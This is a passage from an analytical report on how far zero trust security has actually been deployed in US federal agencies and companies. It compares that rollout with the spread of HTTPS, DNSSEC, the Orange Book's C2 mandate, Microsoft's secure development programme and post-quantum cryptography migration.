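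In June 2026, CISA published a guide that advises technical leaders on how to replace older internet gateways with secure access service edge (SASE), as *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption* (Jamison, 2026) describes. Agencies send traffic through the older gateways for central checks, while SASE is a type of cloud service that combines networking and security. The need for the guide suggests that agencies were still using the perimeter model.

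In December 2026 federal agencies still had to pursue zero trust, but the main civilian deadlines had passed, in September 2024 for M-22-09 and in September 2026 for the targets that agencies had set themselves. The Defense Department's deadline was still ten months away. How agencies should comply also remained open to dispute. The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that it tracked its many component agencies with CISA's maturity model instead of writing a central plan, but GAO recommended that it write one.

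### The British alternative

Although the Jericho Forum began in Britain, the British government did not follow the US in making zero trust compulsory. Its National Cyber Security Centre publishes design principles. *Towards Zero Trust Architecture* (Deng and Inthiran, 2026) groups the UK with Australia and New Zealand as countries whose cyber authorities offer detailed guidance that organisations can adopt or tailor. In Rogers's terms, adoption there is an optional decision.

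A British department can therefore keep relying on perimeter security without missing a zero trust deadline, and auditors can't publish a list of departments that missed one. Departments also have no reason to write a plan just to satisfy an inspector, so those that adopt zero trust may be more committed to it. Nobody seems to have compared the two governments' systems, so we don't know which approach leads to more working controls.

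Deng and Inthiran's own survey gives a little evidence about the effect of advice. They questioned 64 IT and security professionals in the Asia-Pacific region, 34 of them at firms with fewer than 250 employees. Believing that zero trust was necessary was most strongly linked to familiarity with it and a need for cloud computing, and only weakly linked to the number of obstacles people reported. Guidance that makes more people familiar with zero trust might therefore increase support for it. But people who already think zero trust is necessary are also more likely to read about it, and the survey measured opinions rather than the controls these firms used.

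## What agencies and companies deployed

In September 2024 the US government's chief information officer reported that the largest federal agencies had nearly finished the basic work on zero trust. In November 2026 auditors reported that only five of the 22 agencies they examined had fully addressed a selection of federal guidance. The two reports measured different things, so the later result does not mean that agencies fell back. Nobody seems to have published the share of government systems on which zero trust controls are running, so any estimate of the deployment gap has to draw on agencies' own reports, audits of their plans and a few surveys.

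### The government's own figures

Less than four weeks before the deadline, Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, told a conference in Washington that zero trust completion across federal bodies had risen from 81 to 87 percent. FedScoop's *Federal CIO says agencies are nearing completion of zero-trust implementation* also reports her saying that the 24 largest agencies were all in the high nineties. The figure for the largest agencies covered only the basic elements of zero trust, and Martorana warned against treating it as the end of the work.

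Martorana did not define the goals precisely, so it is unclear what the rate counts. If it counts applications, an agency with 100 of them could reach 87 percent by introducing phishing-resistant login for 87. An intruder with a stolen password could still try the other 13, and the agency's risk depends on whether those run the canteen menu or the payroll. If the rate counts tasks, the agency earns as much credit for publishing a policy as for isolating its applications from one another, which is far harder.

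Three months later, her office reported in the Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) that only 52 percent of large agencies had achieved more than 90 percent of the milestones in the 2021 executive order. This is compatible with the September figures, since the order also covered matters such as software security and the investigation of intrusions, but it shows how much the result depends on which tasks are counted.

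The 52 percent probably comes from scores that OMB calculated from agencies' security metrics. In one round, 12 of 23 agencies (52 percent) scored at least 90 out of 100. Protection, including multi-factor login and encryption, was worth 40 points, and identifying risks, detecting attacks, responding and recovering were worth 15 each. Some criteria were closer to preparation than to protection. For instance, the response score partly depended on whether an agency had selected a product for detecting intruders on individual machines, which it could do long before installing the product everywhere.

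The progress agencies reported on login and encryption looks real, but it warrants caution because agencies supplied the metrics and the office that compiled them was also responsible for the policy's success. In spring 2022, months after the order's deadline for multi-factor login, only 13 of dozens of agencies had fully deployed it, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. By the end of 2023, ten large civilian agencies had reported increases of at least 20 percent in phishing-resistant login, and several had reported gains of more than 10 percent in encryption. Agencies inventing their progress would have little reason to report such uneven results.

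### What GAO audited

GAO compared the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies, as they stood in August 2026, with selected guidance from OMB and NIST. It found that five agencies had addressed the guidance and 17 had not fully done so. This finding is about planning, because the auditors only read documents and interviewed officials. They did not try to move from one application to another on an agency's network, or count the systems that still accepted a password.

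GAO had not measured how well agencies carried out their plans, but Bracken began his FedScoop article by saying that they were good at plans and poor at carrying them out. The article's headline was that just five agencies had "fully adopted" zero trust measures. GAO wrote that agencies were continuing to implement zero trust on their systems and warned that gaps in the plans could leave managers unable to direct money and staff where they were needed.

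The count of five also does not distinguish agencies with small omissions from those with large ones. The Departments of Education and Energy each received a single recommendation, to fully identify the "actors" in their systems. The Department of Health and Human Services received six, the first of which was to write a department-wide plan. All three are among the 17. Of the 22 agencies, 20 had full plans and NASA had a partial one.

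GAO told at least four departments to finish identifying their "actors", the people and programs that request access. An agency can't write a narrow permission for an account it doesn't know about. Thirteen agencies had fully recorded the maturity of their most valuable and sensitive systems, as OMB had asked, six had done so partly, and three had not done so at all. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the agency that wrote the maturity model, had not finished rating its systems.

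Gartner (2024) had forecast that 75 percent of federal agencies would fail to implement zero trust policies through 2026 because they lacked money and expertise. We still don't know whether that forecast was right. GAO's figure is similar, at 17 of 22 agencies (77 percent), but it counts agencies with incomplete plans, and an agency's controls may be stronger or weaker than its plan suggests.

### The Defense Department

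The Defense Department has until the end of September 2027 to finish its 91 "target" activities. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) covered 11 of the 45 plans that the department's components had to submit. Seven were complete and on time, three lacked required elements, and the Defense Legal Services Agency had submitted nothing. The auditors picked the 11 to represent a broad range of components, so the proportions may not hold for all 45.

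The Defense Media Activity, which runs the department's news and broadcasting services, explained that it couldn't say what it needed to buy because it had no full list of its own equipment. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service and the legal agency were waiting for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which hosts many of their systems. DISA was building a shared set of zero trust tools called Thunderdome, and the finance service wanted to know what these would cover before planning the rest. By January 2025, Thunderdome covered 85 of the 91 target activities.

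The National Guard Bureau had assumed the Army and the Air Force would include its systems in their plans. In January 2024 it accepted that it needed its own plan, and 17 days later it submitted one that had none of the elements Congress required. The bureau told the auditors it had since added them.

A separate review, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), gives a more favourable impression because it counts programmes that had only reported a plan for zero trust as implementing it. Auditors sent a questionnaire to 24 large business programmes, which handle matters such as pay, health care and logistics and together planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years. Four had no plan for adopting zero trust by the 2027 deadline, and GAO listed the other 20 in a table of programmes "implementing" zero trust.

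The closest figure to a measure of deployment comes from KPMG, a consultancy that advises government organisations on zero trust. KPMG reports that, by the department's own account, it had completed 14 percent of the target activities by the end of 2024. The department had issued its strategy 26 months earlier and had 33 months left, so it would have to work almost five times as fast as it had so far to finish on time. It isn't fair to assume a steady pace, however, because a component that adopts Thunderdome could complete dozens of activities at once.

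In December 2025 the department was still aiming for 2027. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), a presentation by the head of its zero trust office, gave no new completion figure. The 2027 deadline covers only ordinary information technology on the unclassified and secret networks. Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and ventilation, had a provisional date of 2030 for the same level. The more demanding "advanced" level would follow in 2032 for ordinary systems and, provisionally, in 2033 for operational technology.

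Zero trust is even harder to apply to weapon systems. Officials told the inspector general that verifying every process continuously could delay the release of a munition and cause a mission to fail. At the end of 2024 they had not finished the zero trust policies that Congress had ordered for these systems, and they promised them for December 2026. The department could therefore fully meet its 2027 deadline while many of its weapon systems remained outside the programme.

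### The Cloud One breach

In late November 2026 Reuters reported that intruders had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet and runs scores of applications, including one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. According to The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), Reuters relied on five anonymous sources and could not establish who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they took any data. The Air Force declined to comment on specific systems.

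According to the only source who described the cause, the intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of the platform from which administrators manage everything else. Reuters could not identify the vulnerability. The source said that intruders could in theory have used the control plane to check the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts, but it was unclear whether they had.

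This account fits at least two different failures. If the flaw was in the control plane's software and the intruders could reach it directly, they may never have faced a login check, and the remedy would have been to fix the flaw faster. If they broke in somewhere else and then moved to the control plane, the platform lacked the internal barriers that zero trust is supposed to provide, or those barriers did not work. No one has said publicly which of the 91 activities Cloud One had completed. The breach could have resulted from too little zero trust, or it could be a kind of attack that zero trust does not prevent.

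*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) connected the breach with the department's deadline and reported experts' view that zero trust is a moving target, not an end state. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the breach.

The Air Force's zero trust plan was one of the seven that the inspector general had found complete, so a complete plan does not seem to have prevented a serious breach on an Air Force platform. Two sources said the intrusion was discovered during work to upgrade the system. If they are right, the platform may have missed it through monitoring, the part of zero trust that should catch an intruder who has got past the checks. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders had publicly claimed a "100% success rate" against break-in attempts, but they could count only the attempts they had noticed.

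The response also disrupted work on the platform. Some users lost their administrator rights, and the Air Force paused the transfer of other applications to the platform. Staff couldn't update the applications already there, just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. Putting many systems on one platform lets an organisation protect them with one set of controls, but a suspected problem with the platform may force it to halt changes to all of them.

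### What companies report

Companies have no equivalent of GAO, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys, usually by vendors. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 860 security decision-makers for *The State of Zero Trust Security 2023* and found that 61 percent of their organisations had a defined zero trust initiative, up from 24 percent in 2021. These figures don't show how much companies had deployed, because an initiative could be anything from a budget and a project manager to a redesigned network. The respondents were also describing their own work, and Okta had a commercial interest in the results.

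Gartner surveyed 303 security leaders in the last quarter of 2023 and reported that 63 percent of organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy, close to Okta's figure. Gartner's survey was more informative because it also asked how much of their environment the strategy covered. For most organisations, it covered half or less. If a typical strategy covered exactly half, zero trust would cover roughly a third of the systems in the sample, so the true share was probably lower.

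The 63 percent figure may itself be too high. Gartner described its respondents as working for organisations that had implemented zero trust or planned to. If the figure comes from this group, it leaves out every company with no interest in the idea. Fifty-six percent of respondents said their organisation was pursuing zero trust mainly because it is cited as industry best practice, a motive that fits DiMaggio and Powell's account. That is a good reason to start, but a company that adopts a practice for its reputation has less reason to extend it to systems nobody asks about.

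In both the surveys and the federal figures, reported adoption falls as the definition gets stricter. About 60 percent of companies have a zero trust strategy, but perhaps a third or less of company systems are covered. Nobody has tested whether the controls on the covered systems work.

### Why the gap arises

Old systems are the most familiar cause. Martorana said that one of three agencies that had led the way with money from the Technology Modernization Fund had an "extraordinary burden" of them. A program written twenty years ago may accept only a password, and the people who could change it have often retired. The agency can replace the program or put a modern gateway in front of it. Replacing it costs far more, but a gateway doesn't stop an intruder who can reach the program without going through it.

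Lacking an inventory causes trouble earlier, because every later step depends on having one. The Defense Media Activity could not plan without a list of its equipment, and Google needed years to build a reliable list of its own. Cloud services make the problem worse, since a team can start a new server in minutes without telling anyone. GAO found that the government's central monitoring programme still had unfinished work on tracking cloud systems.

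Agencies that depend on a shared service can also end up waiting for each other. The finance service's reasoning was defensible, since no agency wants to buy tools that DISA is about to provide. The department's zero trust office answered that the service still needed its own plan, even if it used another agency's tools. DISA objected that parts of the audit were out of date and that Thunderdome had been in production since February 2024. Either way, the delay came from uncertainty about who would do the work rather than opposition to it. The same kind of delay can happen in any company that rents most of its systems and assumes its suppliers secure them.

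Officials told GAO that they were short of staff and money. This explanation shifts blame to whoever sets the budget, but it is plausible because OMB had told agencies to start largely within their existing budgets. Agencies could also apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which invested about $1 billion across all agencies and purposes between 2021 and 2024. KPMG's consultants think that the technology is rarely the complicated part and that organisations themselves are "the real challenge". Consultants are paid to reorganise their clients, so they have an interest in this view, but Steenbrink's interviews in the Netherlands suggested the same.

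The order in which agencies did the work also widened the gap between the figures they reported and the protection they had. The consultancy Guidehouse observes that many agencies made their earliest and most visible gains in identity, with phishing-resistant login among the first milestones, and that significant work remained in every area five years after the executive order. Login was a good place to start, because attackers often get in with stolen passwords and most staff already had suitable identity cards. Progress was also easy to count, since an official can report how many users have a working card. Before anyone can report how well one application is isolated from another, someone has to map the connections between them, decide which are necessary and cut the rest without breaking anything.

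The reported percentage therefore tends to rise quickly at first and then slow down, even if everyone reports honestly and works equally hard throughout. By the time an agency reaches 87 percent, it has probably done most of the quick tasks, and the remaining 13 percent may take more than 13 percent of the total effort. Google's project followed a similar pattern. Most devices moved in the middle years, and a small group of exceptions remained after management lost interest.

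Self-rating adds to the problem. Under a maturity model, an agency's own staff usually decide whether a system is at the "initial" or the "advanced" stage, and the descriptions leave room for judgement. Staff have a reason to be generous, because high ratings make them look successful and strict ones invite questions about the budget. Outside checks can reduce this bias, and the law requires inspectors general to assess agencies' security programmes independently. But inspectors who examine only an agency's paperwork can be misled by it.

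Some of the gap may be decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense of a policy that exists mainly for show. The clearest candidate is the National Guard Bureau, which was told to produce a plan and submitted a document without the required contents. Most of the other cases look more like shortages of information, staff or money. An agency adopting zero trust only for appearances would be unlikely to tell auditors that it didn't know what equipment it owned. Organisations with excellent paperwork and weak controls are harder to detect, and they would score highest in audits of plans.

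### Whether zero trust reduces harm

The best evidence on whether zero trust controls make breaches rarer or smaller concerns login, which researchers can study because large technology companies record millions of attempts to break into accounts. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Checks that required the owner's device blocked over 94 percent of the attempts that began with phishing and all of the automated ones. Questions about personal knowledge blocked as few as 10 percent of the phishing attempts.

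In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), the Microsoft researchers Lucas Meyer, Sergio Romero and colleagues studied business accounts with suspicious activity and similarly estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent. The reduction was 98.6 percent for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. That figure is more relevant to the finance employee who typed her password into a fake page.

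These effects are very large, and the method of analysis is unlikely to account for all of them. Still, both teams worked for companies that sell or provide the protection they were studying, and organisations that switch on multi-factor login may also be more careful in other ways. More importantly, both studies show only that fewer intruders get into accounts. They don't cover what happens after intruders get in through a software flaw, as Cloud One's reportedly did, or with a forged token, as in the SolarWinds case. The main promise of zero trust is to limit the damage after a break-in, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

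The source that vendors quote most readily is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022*, researched by the Ponemon Institute. It covered 550 organisations. The average breach cost $4.15 million among those that had deployed zero trust and $5.10 million among those that had not. The study's design is a bigger problem than IBM's interest in selling security products. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether zero trust prevents them. Companies with zero trust probably also had larger security teams and newer systems, either of which could make a breach cheaper. Each company also decided for itself whether it had deployed zero trust, so the two groups are loosely defined.

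The saving of about 19 percent is plausible, and modest compared with the results for login alone. Gartner's survey respondents also had modest expectations. For most of their organisations, a zero trust strategy addressed a quarter or less of the overall risk.

The government's recent record doesn't settle the matter either. When Reuters reported the Cloud One breach, it counted at least six other recently disclosed incidents at US agencies, including two at the FBI and one at the Treasury. The government is five years into a zero trust programme, but without it there might have been more breaches or worse ones, since attackers now have AI tools that find weaknesses quickly. Better monitoring would also uncover intrusions that agencies would once have missed, so the number of known breaches could rise while security improved.

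A more informative study would measure how far an intruder gets. An agency could give hired testers one employee's password and laptop and record how many systems they reached in a week. Repeating the test before and after each stage of the programme would show what isolation and narrow permissions had achieved, without waiting for a real attack. The Defense Department is well placed to do this because its 45 components will reach the target level at different times, so those that have finished could be compared with those that have not.

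## Why other security practices spread faster, slower or not at all

Five other security practices spread under different conditions, and they offer some evidence on why organisations adopted zero trust when they did. Comparing the Defense Department's components could show how well zero trust limits an intruder, but it could not explain that timing. Encrypted web traffic (HTTPS) grew from a minority of page loads to a large majority in about five years. DNSSEC, which authenticates the lookups that turn internet names into addresses, still covers few domains after twenty years. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", the US government told some agencies to use operating systems that had passed an official evaluation, which did more to increase the number of evaluations than to improve security. Microsoft reorganised how it wrote software after a series of worms. Post-quantum encryption, the newest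 of the five, has a government deadline, although nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can break current encryption.

Disappointing cases matter as much as successful ones, because without them anything the successes have in common can look like the reason they succeeded. HTTPS and DNSSEC both had an open standard and the support of respected engineers, but DNSSEC's adoption was disappointing. Someone who studied only HTTPS might conclude that those two advantages made it spread.

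### HTTPS and free certificates

Anyone who controls part of the route, such as the owner of a café's wireless network, can read or change a web page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS encrypts the connection. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. The browser checks the certificate before it shows the page.

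Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. Twenty years later, browsers still loaded 55 to 70 percent of pages without it. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to certificates. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. An administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, pay, wait (sometimes for days) and then edit the server's settings, which often took more than an hour. The administrator had to repeat the work every year or so, when the certificate expired. Before 2015, administrators renewed about a fifth of trusted certificates only after they had expired.

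Aas and several of his co-authors had founded Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, to remove both the price and the work of getting a certificate. It opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt asks it to show that it controls the domain, usually by placing a specified file at a specified address on the site. If the file appears there, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, which the program then renews automatically. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people would want to renew them by hand every quarter.

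Automation also kept costs low enough for Let's Encrypt to give certificates away. It had issued 538 million by January 2019, and that May it had 13 full-time staff. According to Let's Encrypt (2025), its first sponsors were Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and the certificate company IdenTrust. Automation also let hosting companies set up HTTPS for their customers. Around 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their services, and firms such as Squarespace and Wix switched on HTTPS for millions of small sites without the owners having to do anything.

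Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on sites to adopt HTTPS. Chrome began labelling HTTP sites "Not Secure" in 2018, and in 2021 it began trying HTTPS first for addresses typed into the browser (Decipher, *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing*, 2025). In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS for the first time. Even a shop owner who had never worried about eavesdroppers could now see that visitors might leave, so adopting HTTPS brought an immediate reward that most preventive measures lack.

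No single breach started the move to encrypted websites. The two teams that created Let's Encrypt were already at work in 2012 and joined forces in May 2013, a month before Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. The disclosures probably increased demand, however. The US government ordered its agencies to encrypt their public websites in 2015, but those sites are a small part of the web.

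Thompson and colleagues report that the HTTPS share of Chrome page loads rose from 30–45 percent in 2015, depending on the platform, to 95–99 percent around 2020. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that HTTPS was used for 98.6 percent of requests by human users in July 2026 on the network of Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company. Firefox's worldwide figure is much lower, around 80 percent of page loads. Published figures differ partly because some count requests, some count page loads and some count websites.

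Free certificates explain the spread of HTTPS among small sites much better than they explain the browser figures. In September 2019 they protected only 3.7 percent of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Popular sites account for most page loads, and most of those sites bought their certificates elsewhere. A company with millions of visitors could always afford the $178 for a certificate. Chrome's general warning also explains only part of the rise, because much of it came before 2018, though some sites may have moved early because they expected the warning. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, writes that Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit.

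### The logistic curve and a test of it

Researchers often describe the spread of a practice with the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to imitate. It is fastest in the middle, and it slows again when few people are left to persuade. The formula is

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the share that has adopted the practice by time t, K is the ceiling it approaches, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The curve follows from a single assumption, that adoption grows at the rate r × p × (1 − p/K), which depends on how many have already adopted and how much room remains.

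The odds of adoption are the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, these odds grow by the same factor every year. Adoption figures for two different years are therefore enough to determine the curve, and a figure for a third year can test it.

Firefox's worldwide figures suit the test because they all come from one browser. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about the web, cites Let's Encrypt statistics that put the share at 39 percent at the start of 2016. Let's Encrypt reports that the share reached about 80 percent after "five years or so", which can be read here as the start of 2021.

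1. At 39 percent, the odds are 39/61, or 0.64.
2. At 80 percent, they are 80/20, or 4.
3. The odds grew 6.26-fold in five years, which is 1.44-fold a year. This gives r = 0.37 and puts the midpoint in early 2017.
4. Five more years should multiply the odds by 6.26 again, to 25. That is a share of 25/26, or 96 percent, at the start of 2026.

In December 2025 the actual share was still about 80 percent, so the prediction was 16 percentage points too high. If Firefox reached 80 percent a year earlier than assumed, the curve predicts 98 percent, which is an even larger error.

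The error comes from the curve's ceiling. Let's Encrypt suspects that much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to internal sites, which have difficulty adopting HTTPS. Nobody owns an address such as 192.168.0.1, which millions of home routers use, so a certificate authority has no owner to verify. In Chrome's data, leaving out private sites raises the HTTPS share on Linux computers from 84 to nearly 97 percent. A ceiling near 80 percent would make the curve fit Firefox's past well, but the figure meant to test the curve would then have been used to fit it. The ceiling can also change. Mozilla (2025) estimates that HTTPS requests rose by at least 1.5 percent when Firefox began trying HTTPS first by default.

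A similar test on Chrome produced a close prediction, but it is weak evidence. The top of Chrome's range was 45 percent in 2015 and 95 percent in 2019, which predicts 98 percent for 2020. The reported figure was about 99 percent, but with only five points left to gain after 2019, almost any rising curve would have come close.

Forecasting from early adoption figures is much harder. Suppose a new practice grows from 1 to 2 percent of companies in a year. The logistic curve predicts 4.0 percent a year later if the ceiling is 100 percent, and 3.6 percent if the ceiling is 10 percent. No ordinary survey could detect that difference. Nine years after the 2 percent reading, however, the first curve reaches 92 percent and the second 10 percent. The early figures contain almost no information about the ceiling because growth slows noticeably only when adoption gets close to it.

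The speed of adoption can also change. A curve fitted to the first twenty years of HTTPS would have forecast many more years of slow growth, because the data gave no sign that free automated certificates would speed it up. The curve summarizes past adoption well, but to forecast with it, one has to know what will stop the growth and that nobody will change the conditions.

### DNSSEC

When a browser looks up a bank's website in the domain name system (DNS), the answer usually comes from a resolver, a server where an internet provider stores answers for reuse. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker could quickly trick a resolver into storing a forged address. Every customer of that provider who tried to visit the bank's website would then go to the attacker's machine.

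The remedy, DNSSEC, already existed. The operator of a domain signs its DNS records with a key, and the registry that runs the domain above it, such as .com, publishes a record that vouches for the key. A resolver can follow these records up to the DNS root and reject a forged answer. In August 2008, within weeks of Kaminsky's disclosure, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered the signing of the .gov domain by January 2009 and told agencies to sign their own domains by December 2009.

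Advocates of DNSSEC could therefore point to a serious flaw, a finished design and a mandate, much like advocates of zero trust after SolarWinds. Yet in 2025 the rates were only 36 percent for validation and 7 percent for secure delegation, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. CircleID explains that the two rates depend on different people. The validation rate is the share of users' lookups that pass through a resolver that checks signatures, which depends mainly on internet providers. The secure delegation rate depends on whether operators have signed their own domains, so 7 percent is the better measure of how many domains have adopted DNSSEC.

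DNSSEC use is still growing, but slowly. The number of records that vouch for domains' keys rose by 795,410 between October 2025 and February 2026, an increase equal to roughly 0.2 percent of the world's domains (Osterweil, 2026). In September 2026, about 10 percent of lookups at Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed domains, according to provisional figures in TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). Only 0.54 percent were validated all the way to the user's end.

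Domain owners and providers both have weak incentives. Visitors are protected only if the domain is signed and their provider checks the signature, so each side pays its own costs but depends on the other for the benefit. The Jericho Forum had the same problem with companies that wanted to authenticate each other's users. Mistakes also have more visible consequences than doing nothing. If an operator replaces a key incorrectly, the domain becomes unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures, and customers complain to the provider. APNIC (2025) found that some providers were turning these checks off again and that some didn't see a clear case for them.

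Other measures reduced the need for DNSSEC. In 2008 software makers quickly released a patch that made Kaminsky's attack much harder and required no work from domain owners. HTTPS later added protection, because an attacker who diverts a bank's customers still lacks the bank's certificate, so their browsers will warn them. However, Aas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can forge lookups might fool the certificate authority, which relies on the same lookup system to check who controls a domain. Even so, a bank deciding where to spend money could reasonably think that HTTPS had dealt with most of the danger.

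Money and automation seem to help adoption. About 60 percent of the Netherlands' .nl domains had DNSSEC by early 2023, apparently because of incentives that included payments. Several national registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, let software update the record used to verify a domain's key, so the owner no longer has to copy it from one company's web form to another's. APNIC compares the manual procedure with the way people obtained certificates before Let's Encrypt. Registries such as the one for .com, which has 42 percent of all domains, need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, before they can automate these updates.

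### "C2 by '92"

The US government had tried to make computer companies build secure products long before DNSSEC. In 1983 a centre within the National Security Agency (NSA) published criteria for rating operating systems, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to let users control who could open their files, record what each user did, and keep remnants of deleted files out of new ones. From B1 upwards, systems also had to label information by classification and keep it from people without clearance.

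Officials expected companies to get their products rated C2 and then move quickly to the higher classes. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that by 1990 evaluators had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Few customers wanted the higher classes. In a navy experiment with secure email, a system built on the strict labelling rules proved almost unusable, and in 1990 Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major company because it thought the market was too small.

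The centre lowered its aim to C2, which a government committee's 1987 policy had required for agency systems that processed national security information. "C2 by '92" became the slogan. No particular breach prompted the policy, which was meant to create demand so that companies would have a reason to go through the evaluation.

The policy did increase the number of evaluations. Lipner's figures show 20 more at C2 from 1991 to 1998, though some were for new versions of the same product. Across all classes, the annual total peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline, and fell to three in 1998. Almost every commercial operating system that agencies could buy had been through a C2 evaluation, so "C2 by '92" was a success in terms of formal adoption. But nobody seems to have counted how many agency computers had the C2 features switched on, and Lipner writes that customers never used some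 of those features.

Companies paid for much of the evaluation process, and evaluators kept asking them to do more. An early draft of the criteria had listed IBM's RACF, a security product for mainframes, as likely to earn a C2 rating. It received only the lower C1 rating in 1984, reportedly because it did not clear the remnants of deleted files, a step IBM's engineers thought would slow the computer too much. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2, but evaluators were demanding more by the mid-1980s. To satisfy them, companies hired people to write documents that did not help the developers.

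In the late 1990s researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated systems fared no better under attack than others. The evaluators had checked whether a system had the right features and paperwork, while intruders looked for programming mistakes. The threat had also changed. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* points out that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, but by 1992 organisations were connecting theirs to networks. Many people outside government hardly knew the criteria. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that familiarity was uneven among manufacturers, auditors and users.

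Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products. The Jericho Forum's founders later relied on customer demand in a similar way. Lipner credits the Orange Book with making companies more aware of security, but leaves open whether they would have added the C2 features without it. In 2014 the American program that succeeded the Orange Book scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

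### Microsoft's secure development programme

Lipner had reviewed the Orange Book before its publication, and he later created and led Microsoft's programme to remove the coding mistakes that evaluations had missed. The programme had an unusually clear trigger in 2001, when the worms Code Red and Nimda spread around the world through flaws in Microsoft's web server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, told all employees in a memo to choose security over new features when the two conflicted.

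Microsoft interrupted work on Windows for several weeks while developers took security training and searched their code for flaws. By 2004 it had turned the effort into a compulsory process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Before developers build a product, they consider how someone might attack it. They then run tools that search the code for known types of mistake, and must pass a security review before release.

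Microsoft was the only company that had to act, and it owned the code, employed the developers and paid for the work. Rogers would call this an authority decision, but Gates had far more control over a Windows developer than OMB has over an agency. A manager who ignored the process risked missing a release date, whereas an agency that misses a zero trust deadline faces no set penalty. Microsoft also had a commercial motive, since customers were asking whether they could safely run its software.

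The memo could not fix the copies of Windows that customers were already using. Blaster, the worm that the Jericho Forum used as an argument against the perimeter, appeared in August 2003, 19 months after the memo. A supplier can change its own practice quickly, but its customers benefit only as they install the new versions.

The evidence for adoption is thin. Lipner's team ran the process company-wide, but no public data show what share of Microsoft's code went through it each year. Information about other software companies is even scarcer, and the US government no longer requires its suppliers to declare that they follow secure practices. This case also doesn't show that a memo from the top is enough, because memos that changed nothing rarely become well known.

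### Post-quantum encryption

When a browser opens an HTTPS connection to a website, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, but that a large enough quantum computer could. Post-quantum methods rely on other problems, which cryptographers believe neither kind of computer could solve in a useful time.

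OMB states in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) that no quantum computer able to break current public-key encryption is yet known to exist, but that one may appear in the coming decade. An adversary can already record encrypted traffic to decrypt later, so a personnel file that has to stay secret for twenty years is at risk today if the computer arrives in ten.

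The post-quantum mandate therefore came without a triggering incident. President Trump signed an executive order on 22 June 2026, and OMB's memo followed two days later. Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit migration plans. They have until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace digital signatures there, and until 2035 to finish the rest. GovCIO's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* cites a 2024 OMB estimate that migrating the priority systems would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. OMB advises agencies to save money by migrating during upgrades they already plan.

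GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), published on 6 October, is the only systematic measurement so far. It examined whether 24 agencies had listed their systems with vulnerable cryptography, worked out what replacing it would cost and tested the new methods. None had fully addressed all three practices. According to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026), only one agency had fully addressed any of them. Most inventories left out some of the most important systems. Agencies lacked experts in cryptography and automated tools for finding it, and one department had more than four million devices to search.

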